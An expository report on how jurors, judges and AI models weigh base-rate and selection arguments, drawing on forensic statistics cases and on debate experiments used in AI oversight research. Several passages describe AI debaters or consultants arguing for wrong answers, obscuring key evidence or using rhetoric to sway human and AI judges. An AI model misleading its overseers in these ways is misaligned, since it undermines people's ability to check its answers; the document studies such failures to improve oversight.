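The defence argument would have been much stronger if the police had found the suspect by searching a database. Suppose that any of a million people could have left a trace of DNA, and the police, who have no suspect, search a database and find a man whose profile matches. One person in 10,000 has that profile, so about 100 innocent people among the million would also match, and without other evidence there is only about a 1% chance that the DNA is his. If he had instead been the neighbour with the bandage, whom the detective already thought 10% likely to be guilty, the same match would have raised that probability to 99.9%.

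Statistical Consultants Ltd describes this on its website as a multiple comparisons problem, because a search that makes enough comparisons will find some matches by chance. In a database of 20,000 innocent people, there is an 86% chance that at least one has the profile in this example.

A lawyer who points this out is making a selection argument, about how this man came to be in front of the jury. To evaluate it, jurors have to know whether the police suspected him before they found the match. "He is only one of many people who would match" is a strong argument after a database search, but a weak one about the neighbour, because it uses the wrong reference class, everyone in the city. Thompson and Schumann's students saw only the second kind of case, so their answers do not show whether they could tell the two apart.

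### DNA and shoeprints in mock trials

The wording of a statistic can matter as much as an opponent's argument. In another experiment, Thompson and Schumann told 144 students about a robbery suspect whose hair matched one found in the robber's ski mask. Some students read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. Others read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million. The first group put the probability of guilt at 72% on average, and the second at 53%. In the first group, 22% of students answered exactly 98%, the figure the prosecutor's fallacy gives, compared with 4% in the second. The correct answer, based on the students' own estimates before they learned of the match, averaged 93%, so even the first group's estimates were too low on average.

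*Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) cites nine studies published between 1987 and 2014 in which mock jurors generally gave forensic evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires. But *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson, 2013) found that students and members of a county jury pool weighed DNA evidence about correctly overall. They gave it too much weight when the risk of the laboratory reporting a false match was high compared with the risk of a coincidental match.

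The risk of laboratory error makes it harder to say how much weight a DNA match should get. If one person in a million has a DNA profile, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 tests of innocent people, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is about 1,000, not a million. A juror who gives the match less weight than the expert's one-in-a-million figure seems to require may be reasoning well.

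Thompson and Newman allowed for this in an experiment with 541 American adults, who read about a man on trial for sexual assault. An expert testified that either his DNA or his shoe matched evidence from the victim's bathroom. Participants estimated how likely it was that coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence would incriminate an innocent man. Thompson and Newman then calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each person's estimates and compared it with how much that person's opinion of the defendant had changed.

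People who rated the chance of guilt on a scale where each step changed the odds roughly tenfold gave the DNA about as much weight as their own estimates required. But they underweighted the shoeprint by a factor of about 30, even though the expert used the same figures for both. Their trust seems to have depended on both the number and the method behind it.

Other participants wrote down the odds of guilt themselves. The typical person in this group updated as if the match had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, when their own estimates implied about 98. Most wrote odds of one or two digits, and Thompson and Newman think people may find it easier to tick a box for an extreme probability than to produce one. The answer format may also explain some of the underweighting in other experiments. Debate judges face this problem only if they have to give a confidence as well as pick a winner.

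Participants were also poor at recognising their own confusion. They rated their understanding of the forensic evidence at 6 out of 7 on average, yet 64% accepted at least one statement based on the same mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy, and 49% accepted at least one based on the defence attorney's fallacy. Of those who heard the expert describe the strength of the evidence in words alone, 26% made the first kind of mistake, compared with 78% of those who heard how rare a match was.

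Jurors seem somewhat more capable in more realistic trials. *Science in the Jury Box* describes an experiment in which people who had responded to a jury summons watched videotaped testimony about mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. The prosecution said the test would rule out 99.98% of people, meaning that one person in 5,000 would match. The figure did not overwhelm the jurors, who made more errors in favour of the defence than in favour of the prosecution. Hans, Kaye and colleagues ran a mock trial with 480 members of a jury pool and found that they understood the same kind of evidence moderately well, and that more educated jurors understood it better.

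Real jurors also discuss the evidence before they vote. Thompson and Schumann thought that discussion might expose fallacies or might lead the jury to adopt the most persuasive one. Their results show why either could happen. A jury of 12 drawn from people like their 73 students would have about a 95% chance of including at least one person who rejected both arguments, but on average eight of its members would accept the defence argument. A juror who rejected both would have to explain the mistake to most of the others, and might not know the correct argument either.

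### Magistrate judges and a falling barrel

Courtroom judges have much more practice than jurors at weighing opposing arguments. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) studied 167 American federal magistrate judges to test whether this practice protects them from common errors.

In one problem, a falling barrel injured a man outside a warehouse. Workers there secured 1 in every 1,000 barrels negligently. A negligently secured barrel had a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a safely secured one had a 1% chance. The task was to judge how likely it was that negligence had caused the accident.

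Of every 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 negligently, and 90 of those would break loose. They would secure the other 99,900 safely, and 999 of those would break loose. So negligence would cause 90 of 1,089 accidents, or 8.3%.

The magistrate judges chose between four ranges. About 40% correctly chose 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76 to 100%. If both groups gave the other evidence its proper weight, the weight they gave the base rate (b) was at least 0.81 in the first group and below 0.50 in the second. A panel of these judges would therefore have been badly split, and the few who chose the middle ranges would have determined whether its majority was right.

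The magistrate judges did better than the Harvard doctors and students in the earlier medical problem, of whom 11 in 60 were right. But the comparison overstates how much better they did, because the judges chose between four ranges and could be right a quarter of the time by guessing, while the doctors and students had to come up with a number. On the other hand, choosing a range is closer to what a debate requires, since a debate judge can pick the right side without calculating 8.3%. The magistrate judges also had no lawyer to point out the 999 safely secured barrels that would break loose.

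Later work by the same researchers casts more doubt on using confidence to weight votes. They gave Florida trial judges a short arithmetic puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. Judges who gave that answer estimated, on average, that 91% of other judges would solve the puzzle, while those who solved it estimated 65%.

### Probable but not proved

In the barrel problem, many judges got a probability wrong. People may also judge a probability correctly but refuse to act on it, as in Wells's bus experiment. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) calls this the Wells effect.

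Courts have been similarly reluctant to accept some statistics. Thompson and Schumann reported in 1987 that most American jurisdictions allowed experts to tell juries how rare a matching feature was. But courts almost always rejected "naked" statistical evidence, such as the fact that one company runs 90% of the buses on a route, offered to prove that its bus had hit someone.

The philosopher Lewis Ross asks what could justify this reluctance, since the statistics in these cases make it more likely than not that the defendant is responsible. One defence is that the statistical evidence would be the same even if the defendant were not responsible. The company would still run 80% of the area's buses if a rival's bus had killed the dog, but a witness who is right 80% of the time would probably have named the rival. A post on Oxford University Press's blog makes a related point about a company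 with 90% of the buses. If you blame the company on that basis and are wrong, there is nothing to explain, because "you took a gamble and you lost", whereas you would want to know why a witness was wrong.

Courts also have practical reasons not to rely on market share alone. If they did, the largest bus company would pay for every accident that nobody could trace, and its rivals would have less reason to drive carefully. But *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in the *Florida State University Law Review*, argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil judgment.

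The first defence, whatever its merits in court, does not carry over to a debate whose only aim is the true answer. Its test is whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant were not responsible, which is a question about the likelihood ratio. A base rate affects the prior odds instead, so it always fails this test. In the cab problem, a judge who admitted only evidence that passed would keep the witness, ignore the number of cabs and arrive at 80% instead of 41%. Over 100 bus accidents like the one in Wells's experiment, a judge who always blamed the larger company would be right about 80 times, while one who never did would be right about 20 times.

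A debate judge may have other reasons to be wary of a bare statistic. If a debater has access to the bus timetable but mentions only the company's share of buses, the judge should wonder what the timetable shows. The practical argument about incentives has a counterpart in training. A debater that can win by quoting how often a type of claim is true has little reason to investigate the particular claim, and would do badly on the exceptions. Both are reasons to ask for better evidence when it is available, but if there is none, the judge should still go with the base rate.

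### The Sally Clark case

Jurors in real trials do not always resist statistics. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons. De Econometrist's *Should Statistics Be Used in Court?* (2026) recounts that the jury had heard that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden, unexplained infant deaths) in one family was 1 in 73 million.

The figure came from squaring 1 in 8,543, an estimate of the chance of one cot death in a family like hers. Squaring it is correct only if a first cot death doesn't make a second more likely. Brothers share genes and a home, which was good reason to doubt this. If a first death made a second ten times as likely, the correct figure would have been 1 in 7.3 million.

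Even an accurate figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Treating it as that probability is the prosecutor's fallacy. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders of infants by their mother, and the jury needed to compare the two rates. Statistical Consultants Ltd notes that double infant murder is rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that two cot deaths happen in one family in 73 million and two murders in one family in 730 million. Without any medical evidence, the odds would be 10 to 1 that Clark was innocent.

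The court overturned the convictions in 2003, after it emerged that the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed laboratory reports suggesting that one of the boys had died of natural causes. The statistics were therefore not the only reason for the reversal.

A California jury had heard a similar argument in the 1960s. It convicted Malcolm Collins and his wife of robbery after the prosecutor claimed that only one couple in 12 million would share all the features witnesses had described, such as the woman's blonde ponytail, the man's beard and the yellow car. The state's Supreme Court reversed Collins's conviction in 1968.

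If these figures persuaded the jurors, the cases are counterexamples to the idea that people distrust statistics, but they are consistent with base-rate neglect. A juror who took 1 in 73 million as the probability of Clark's innocence would have been impressed by a statistic while neglecting the base rate of double infant murder. An honest debater in her position would have to attack the false figure, supply the missing rate, and explain why the comparison matters. Many people in the cab experiments failed to use this kind of argument.

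No one can know how much either figure influenced the verdict, because both juries heard other evidence, juries rarely explain their decisions, and no second jury heard the same case without the number. Mock trials solve these problems by letting researchers change only the statistic or its wording, assign people at random, and calculate the correct answer. But they usually lack days of testimony, skilled lawyers and real consequences, and most of the experiments described here measured individuals' opinions rather than a jury's verdict after discussion.

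Famous cases are selected evidence too. Clark's case became well known because the court eventually freed her. If a jury ignores a sound statistic and acquits a guilty person, people are much less likely to discover the mistake. Famous cases prove that bad statistics can reach a jury without an adequate reply, but even a long list of them would not show that jurors trust bad statistics more often than they dismiss good ones.

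## Debate experiments with human judges

Debate experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often judges accept a bad argument and how often they reject a good one. In most of these experiments, people answer correctly more often after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser. However, the questions usually depend on a particular fact, not on a base rate or on how a debater selected its evidence.

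### Debates about a hidden text

In the earliest experiments, published in two 2022 papers, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that neither one nor two rounds of argument helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. Their debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were right more often after debates than after consultancies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

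The 2024 experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also hid the text from the judge. People made 953 judgments and were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In about three quarters of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In about two thirds of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In about a quarter, the judge had misread the debate or missed something important.

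These debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine, so base rates could add little. If the question is why a character in a story left home, a passage in which she gives her reason nearly settles it, and it hardly matters how often people in fiction leave home for that reason.

One debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge has no reason beforehand to favour either. Because the prior odds are even, a judge who ignores base rates (b = 0) reaches the same verdict as one who weighs them correctly (b = 1).

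Debaters also have little need for selection arguments, because they can answer a misleading quotation with the passage that corrects it. Consistent with this, most errors in these debates happened when the honest side failed to produce the right passage. The 12% error rate is therefore good evidence that debate brings out hidden facts, but little evidence of how judges weigh facts that both sides have already presented.

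### Disputed claims and a trusted adviser

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on public controversies rather than stories. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views, to assess factual claims, for example about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after each session.

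| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% before, 71% after | 63% before, 56% after |
| Sceptical | 62% before, 69% after | 59% before, 64% after |
| All | 63% before, 70% after | 61% before, 60% after |

Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy overall, although the difference among sceptical judges could be due to chance. Much of the advantage came from judges who started with the correct answer. Among mainstream judges in that group, about 13% abandoned the correct answer after a debate and 36% after a consultancy.

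Judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent even without a second debater. They changed their answer 75% of the time when they were wrong and a correct consultant contradicted them, compared with 51% of the time when they were right and an incorrect consultant contradicted them.

Judges in this study had few chances to favor an anecdote over a statistic. Two AI models classified the persuasion strategies in the transcripts and found that debaters mostly presented evidence that conflicted with the other side's and rarely told stories. The debaters had not been trained on judges' verdicts, so they could not have learned whether stories would have worked better.

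Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran an experiment in which a base rate mattered, though it was not a debate. They asked 106 people a total of 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, learned that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help people evaluate that answer.

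GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, which is the base rate for any one of its answers. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would have done slightly better than either group.

At least some participants knowingly relied on this base rate. One wrote that the question was too difficult and that there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This was sensible, but participants' research was supposed to help them spot the 25% of answers that were wrong. Instead, they became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research even when those answers were wrong, although their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

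A common explanation was that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. How much this should count depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose the odds that the AI is right start at 3 to 1, or 75%, and a search never casts doubt on a right answer. If the search exposes half of all wrong answers, finding nothing should raise the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%. If it exposes only one wrong answer in ten, the odds should rise to just 3.3 to 1, or 77%.

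The participants' searches were probably closer to the weaker kind. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. People who treated such a search as thorough made an error much like selection neglect, because they overlooked how their search had filtered what they saw.

Recchia and colleagues also tried very short debates in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older AI model. Participants who could talk to the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw its arguments for both answers and 75% for the model alone.

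This raises a problem for the usual comparison between debate and consultancy. Researchers normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it scores 50%. An AI that chooses its own answers is often right, so always trusting it is a much harder baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published oversight method that had beaten this baseline with human judges and a then-leading AI model.

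### Beliefs before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start with the wrong belief. Their five experiments with human judges produced 507 judgments about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each person first chose between two general claims, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. About half the participants started with the wrong general belief.

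In the main debate experiment, 92 people judged a specific claim, read a debate about it and judged it again. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four changed from right to wrong.

The 80 people who questioned a single AI (consultancy) showed no such gain. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the claim they had judged beforehand, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

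The 19 corrections against four new errors are the best evidence for debate here. The final scores are less convincing, because the debate group finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group and, with so few people, the margin of error on that gap is about 15 points. Accuracy among people who started with the wrong general belief more than doubled, from 20% to 44%, but most of them still gave the wrong answer.

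Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. They offer this to explain why human judges gained more than most of their AI judges. In the supersonic debate, the honest side could point out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and anyone who accepts this knows that supersonic airliners exist. In the cab problem, the judge already has every fact she needs but combines them incorrectly. The gain from 41% to 58% may not carry over to base-rate errors of that kind.

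### What juries added

Carro and colleagues also tested majority voting, which theorists had proposed as a defence against judges' errors. After the experiment, they sorted judges into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

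Weighted voting had the highest final score of any method tried with people, but it got only 47 of the 72 groups right, compared with 45 for simple voting. Both methods got 14 more groups right after the debate than before it.

The members' initial beliefs mattered far more than how they voted. In half of the groups, most members began with the right general belief, and 86% of these groups reached the right answer by weighted voting. Only 44% did in the other half, where most members began with the wrong belief.

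In a separate experiment, group discussion did not improve accuracy either. People read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. There was no sign that a person with a better argument could persuade the rest of the group, although few of these disputes would have depended on a difficult argument about probability.

Judges were right more often when they were highly confident. After reading the debate, they were right 61% of the time overall in the main debate and discussion experiments, and 75% of the time in the 28% of judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more. This supports weighting votes by confidence when the question is whether some technology exists. Weighting may not help with something like the cab problem, where people who ignore the base rate have more reason to feel sure.

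### The same rhetoric for either side

Liu and colleagues kept the debate format fixed and changed how one side argued, whereas the other experiments so far compare debate with something else. This makes theirs the most useful design for studying judges' errors. Two AI debaters argued about who was guilty in a detective story that the judges had not read. One accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the original story had been most inclined to blame. Each debater presented some facts, made an argument and then gave a rebuttal.

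For each of four stories, the researchers wrote one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical treatment, for a total of 68 debates. The treatments were returning repeatedly to an initial point, speaking at greater length, using technical language and committing logical fallacies. The side accusing the culprit used the treatment in half of the treated debates and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half, so the design can separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

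The analysis included 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The first speaker was chosen by 66.9% of judges when that speaker used a treatment and by 49.7% when the second speaker used one. Half of this 17.2-point difference, 8.6 points, is the average advantage of using a treatment. The 95% confidence interval for this advantage runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small.

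Nearly all of that advantage may have gone to second speakers. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a treatment. But only 72 people judged those debates, so the figure could be off by about 10 points in either direction.

The researchers kept a treated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the treated side and moved none of them away. The 8.6 points therefore reflect rhetoric that had already shown some promise, and a random sample of rhetoric might have had less effect. Debaters that learn from thousands of verdicts would go through a similar but much harsher selection.

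They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the treatment. For example, if a debater drew a sweeping conclusion from a single incident, nobody told the judge that one incident was too few. A good reply might have reduced the effect. A selection argument would belong in that reply, so the experiment leaves it out.

The estimates for each treatment were too imprecise to be useful by themselves:

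| Treatment | Judges | Estimated shift towards the treated side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to an initial point | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Technical language | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Greater length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

All four intervals include zero, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the treatments differed in strength. Lengthening the speech had the largest estimated effect, but the longer speeches also contained an additional relevant reason, so a judge who gave that reason some weight was not necessarily making a mistake.

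The fallacies are the closest of the four to selected evidence. One of them was hasty generalisation, drawing a broad conclusion from limited or unrepresentative cases. But the researchers split only 76 judges among seven fallacies, an average of about 11 each. Reliably detecting a 7-point shift for a single treatment would take roughly 370 judges, as many as in the whole experiment.

### Speaking order, suspicion and confidence

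Speaking order seemed to matter more than the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. The argument that came first also had more influence on Thompson and Schumann's students, who read about the rare blood type.

But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing two pairs of stories. People may have found one pair harder. However, the six AI models did slightly better on that pair when they read the ordinary debates, with 8 right verdicts out of 12 compared with 5 for the other pair. Order and difficulty may both have affected the results.

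Judges were right just over 51% of the time in both ordinary and treated debates. The treatments were unlikely to change this average much because they helped the right side as often as the wrong one. The debates may still have taught judges something. The researchers deliberately chose a suspicious-looking rival and did not ask judges for a verdict before the debate, so the judges' initial accuracy is unknown.

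After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased argument and on which side. In the treated debates, 30% of judges correctly identified the side using the treatment. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but they were hardly more accurate (52% compared with 51%). They seem to have penalized the side with the suspicious rhetoric whether or not it was right about the culprit.

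Many people also saw bias where the researchers had added none. In ordinary debates, 49% of judges reported bias, compared with 55% in debates with added bias. This suggests that a selection argument, such as accusing an opponent of cherry-picking, may make judges more suspicious without making them better at telling when the accusation matters.

Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy here. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges also tended weakly to choose the treated side. In the experiments on science and technology, confident judges were right more often than the rest. One possible reason is that a question about supersonic aircraft can have a decisive fact that justifies confidence, whereas skilful rhetoric can make judges confident about a mystery that has no such fact. A jury that weighted votes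 by confidence could do better on science and technology questions and worse on mysteries.

### When concrete evidence is the better guide

After the verdict, 242 judges wrote usable explanations of how they had decided. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. At first sight, this supports trusting concrete details over general reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of the usual advice about base rates.

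Most of the difference came from one story.

| Story | Right, among judges who relied on physical evidence | Right, among other judges |
|---|---|---|
| The Diamond Necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| The other two stories | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |
| All stories | 43 of 56 (77%) | 86 of 186 (46%) |

Judges rarely mentioned physical evidence in the two stories they found hardest, which alone would lower the average for the "other judges". In the two easier stories, the gap was 77% to 61%, but this combines a large advantage in one story with a small disadvantage in the other.

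In *The Diamond Necklace*, a wealthy hostess leaves her necklace on a bed during a party, and it disappears. The culprit, Fiona, was wearing pointed heels that leave dents in carpet. The other main suspect, a retired colonel, was wearing a baggy suit with large pockets. Both had left the room to visit the same part of the apartment. Of the 13 judges who decided mainly on who had the opportunity, only two were right. Many of the 13 focused on the colonel's pockets and overlooked the heel marks.

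Those judges gave too much weight to weak evidence. If both guests could have reached the bedroom, evidence that one of them could has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change a judge's estimate. The marks of pointed heels are much more probable if Fiona went into the room than if the colonel did. If they were ten times as probable, a judge who started at even odds should be 91% sure that it was Fiona.

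So preferring a concrete clue to a more general argument was correct here under Bayes' rule. Since no base rate favoured either of the two suspects, the verdict depended entirely on which evidence distinguished between them. A judge who had learned to distrust vivid details would have done worse. In the cab problem, however, the base rate outweighs the eyewitness's testimony under the same rule.

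It is less clear that drawing judges' attention to physical evidence, which Liu and colleagues suggest testing, would improve verdicts. Judges chose for themselves what to rely on, and some may have picked their reasons after picking a suspect. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect them from rhetoric. In the treated debates, judges who cited it sided with the treated debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their decisions.

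### An experiment on base rates and selection

None of these experiments directly varied base-rate or selection arguments, and no other known debate experiment has done so. But the detective debates provide most of a suitable design. A debater would make the same argument, word for word, in one case where it should win and in another where it should lose.

A single fact in the case file can determine whether a base-rate argument is correct. In a version of the cab problem, one debater argues that the cab was probably Green because 85% of the cabs in the city are Green. In some files, the district where the accident happened has the same mix of cabs as the city. In others, half of the district's cabs are Blue, so the debater's figure is true but comes from the wrong reference class.

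A selection argument can work in the same way. One debater shows five patients whom a treatment helped, and the other objects that the first chose which records to show. In some files, the five came from 20 records, which makes the objection decisive. In others, they came from six, so the objection is still true but lowers the likelihood ratio only from 243 to about 146. The table assumes prior odds of 1 to 10 for the higher success rate and a witness who is right 80% of the time.

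| Argument | Fact in the file | Correct probability | Should the argument win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of the city's cabs are Green | The district has the same mix | 59% that the cab was Green | Yes |
| 85% of the city's cabs are Green | Half of the district's cabs are Blue | 20% that the cab was Green | No |
| The opponent chose these five records | It chose from 20 | 79% that the lower success rate is right | Yes |
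| The opponent chose these five records | It chose from 6 | 6% that the lower success rate is right | No |

Other judges would read the same files and a debate in which the debater replaces the base-rate or selection argument with a different point of the same length. The experimenter could then measure how much the argument increases the debater's share of the vote when it is right and when it is wrong. If the increase is 25 percentage points when it is right and 20 when it is wrong, judges find the argument persuasive but can barely tell when it applies. If the increases are 25 and 5, they can tell when it applies. Increases of zero in both cases would mean that judges ignore such arguments.

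This would need more people than the detective debates. For one type of argument, detecting a 20-point difference between the two gains would take about 200 judges in each of the four groups, or 800 in total. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 3,100 in total.

The experiment should change so that the opponent replies to the argument, since a base-rate argument that works only when nobody answers it is of little use in a debate. Each side should speak first in half of the debates about each story, to separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story. The experiment should also use many more than four stories. Accuracy among the judges who explained their decisions ranged from 29% in one story to 72% in another, so a few unusual stories could dominate the result.

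Judges should give a probability as well as a verdict. Suppose a judge has a b of 0.3, a typical value for a bare statistic. In the cab problem, she would put the probability of Blue at 70%. If a good argument doubled her b to 0.6, she would say 59% and still vote for Blue. An experimenter who counted only votes would conclude that the argument had failed, even though it had removed a large part of her error.

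A few questions after the verdict could help show whether judges misunderstood an argument that failed to persuade them, thought it irrelevant or held it against the debater. For example, experimenters might ask judges how many of the Green cabs the witness would mistakenly call Blue, and have them rate each debater's fairness.

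## AI models as judges

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people could give, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. That model may have learned from human writing to undervalue correct base-rate and selection arguments, as people do. A developer who trained it to imitate human judges would be teaching it their errors directly.

### Base rates in AI models

Like people, AI models can use a base rate and still condemn someone else for using one. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the questions about doctors, nurses and surgery that Cao and colleagues had asked people. Each model estimated who was the doctor, before and after being told who had performed surgery, and also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

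The models came about as close to Bayes' rule as people did, but this is weak evidence that they handle base rates well. At least 99% of the time, they said that no nurses perform surgery. If so, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and a judge who ignored the base rate would get the same answer as one who used it. The human participants thought that some nurses perform surgery, so they had a harder problem.

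In a second experiment, the models made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated someone who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. On the 1-to-7 scales that Cao and colleagues used, people's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1.

Part of this may be consistent with the models' assumptions. If only doctors perform surgery, the man and the woman are both doctors, and the statement is wrong. This explanation works less well for butchers, since someone who carves a pig could be a cook. But the models, unlike people, judged the statement at least as harshly when the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker. An AI judge might therefore penalize a debater for using a base rate about men and women on a wider range of topics than a person would.

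Disapproval did not always affect how the models treated the person. When they had imaginary money to share, Claude gave nothing to someone who made the statement about doctors and 15 cents to someone who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents, respectively.

Both models are old, as GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Two broader studies of bias also tested older models. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs of problems that were identical except that one contained a detail that tends to bias people. One set covered base rates together with irrelevant numbers, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. In that set, the biasing detail moved the models' average answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the results are pooled, so they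 don't show how much base rates contributed.

Instructions meant to reduce these biases made the models less accurate. One such instruction, used in a later part of the study, was that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". This is poor advice on base rates, because base rates are records of similar situations.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a set of classic puzzles 100 times each. Ten of the puzzles were about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered all ten correctly, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus usually answered eight correctly. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash usually answered five correctly, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Vitali and Banaji note that models have since reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Calculating a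 probability from stated figures is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a current model.

However, these were the original published puzzles, which may well be in the models' training data along with their solutions. A model could reproduce the cab problem's answer of 41% without being able to judge when a base rate should outweigh the other evidence. A better test would change the story and the numbers so that siding with the base rate sometimes leads to the wrong verdict. For example, if the witness who says the cab was Blue is right 95% of the time, the cab probably was Blue, but a model that had only learned to side with the base rate would pick Green. The test should also include disputes over the reference class, which the classic puzzles leave out.

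### When debate helps an AI judge

Early results with AI judges were mixed. In 2024, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* extended debate to mathematics, coding, logic and problems with images. Debate did better than consultancy when the consultant had to argue for an answer assigned at random. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that when the text was hidden from the judge, training the debaters against copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

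Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak judge who can see the whole problem. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic decided whether to agree with it, and the judge said whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference.

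Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as one side's opinion without checking them. With only five pairings, it is hard to know how much each condition mattered, or whether both reflect how capable the models were. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that added mathematics problems, reports that debate helped once the judge was above a certain level of ability.

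A judge can check some parts of a base-rate argument more easily than others. In the cab problem, the judge can check that the witness would mistake 17 of 85 Green cabs for Blue ones, just as a judge can test a critic's claim that a program fails on a particular input. But calculation can't settle whether to count the cabs in the city or those in the district. Similarly, in a selection argument, the judge can use a log to check how many records a debater opened, but still has to understand why the number matters.

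Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique accounted for nearly all of the debate's effect. This may not hold for base-rate arguments, because the judge may need the other side's reply to see that an accurate figure comes from the wrong reference class.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges debates from the science and technology collection they used with people. The table shows how often some of the AI judges were right before and after reading a debate.

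| AI judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
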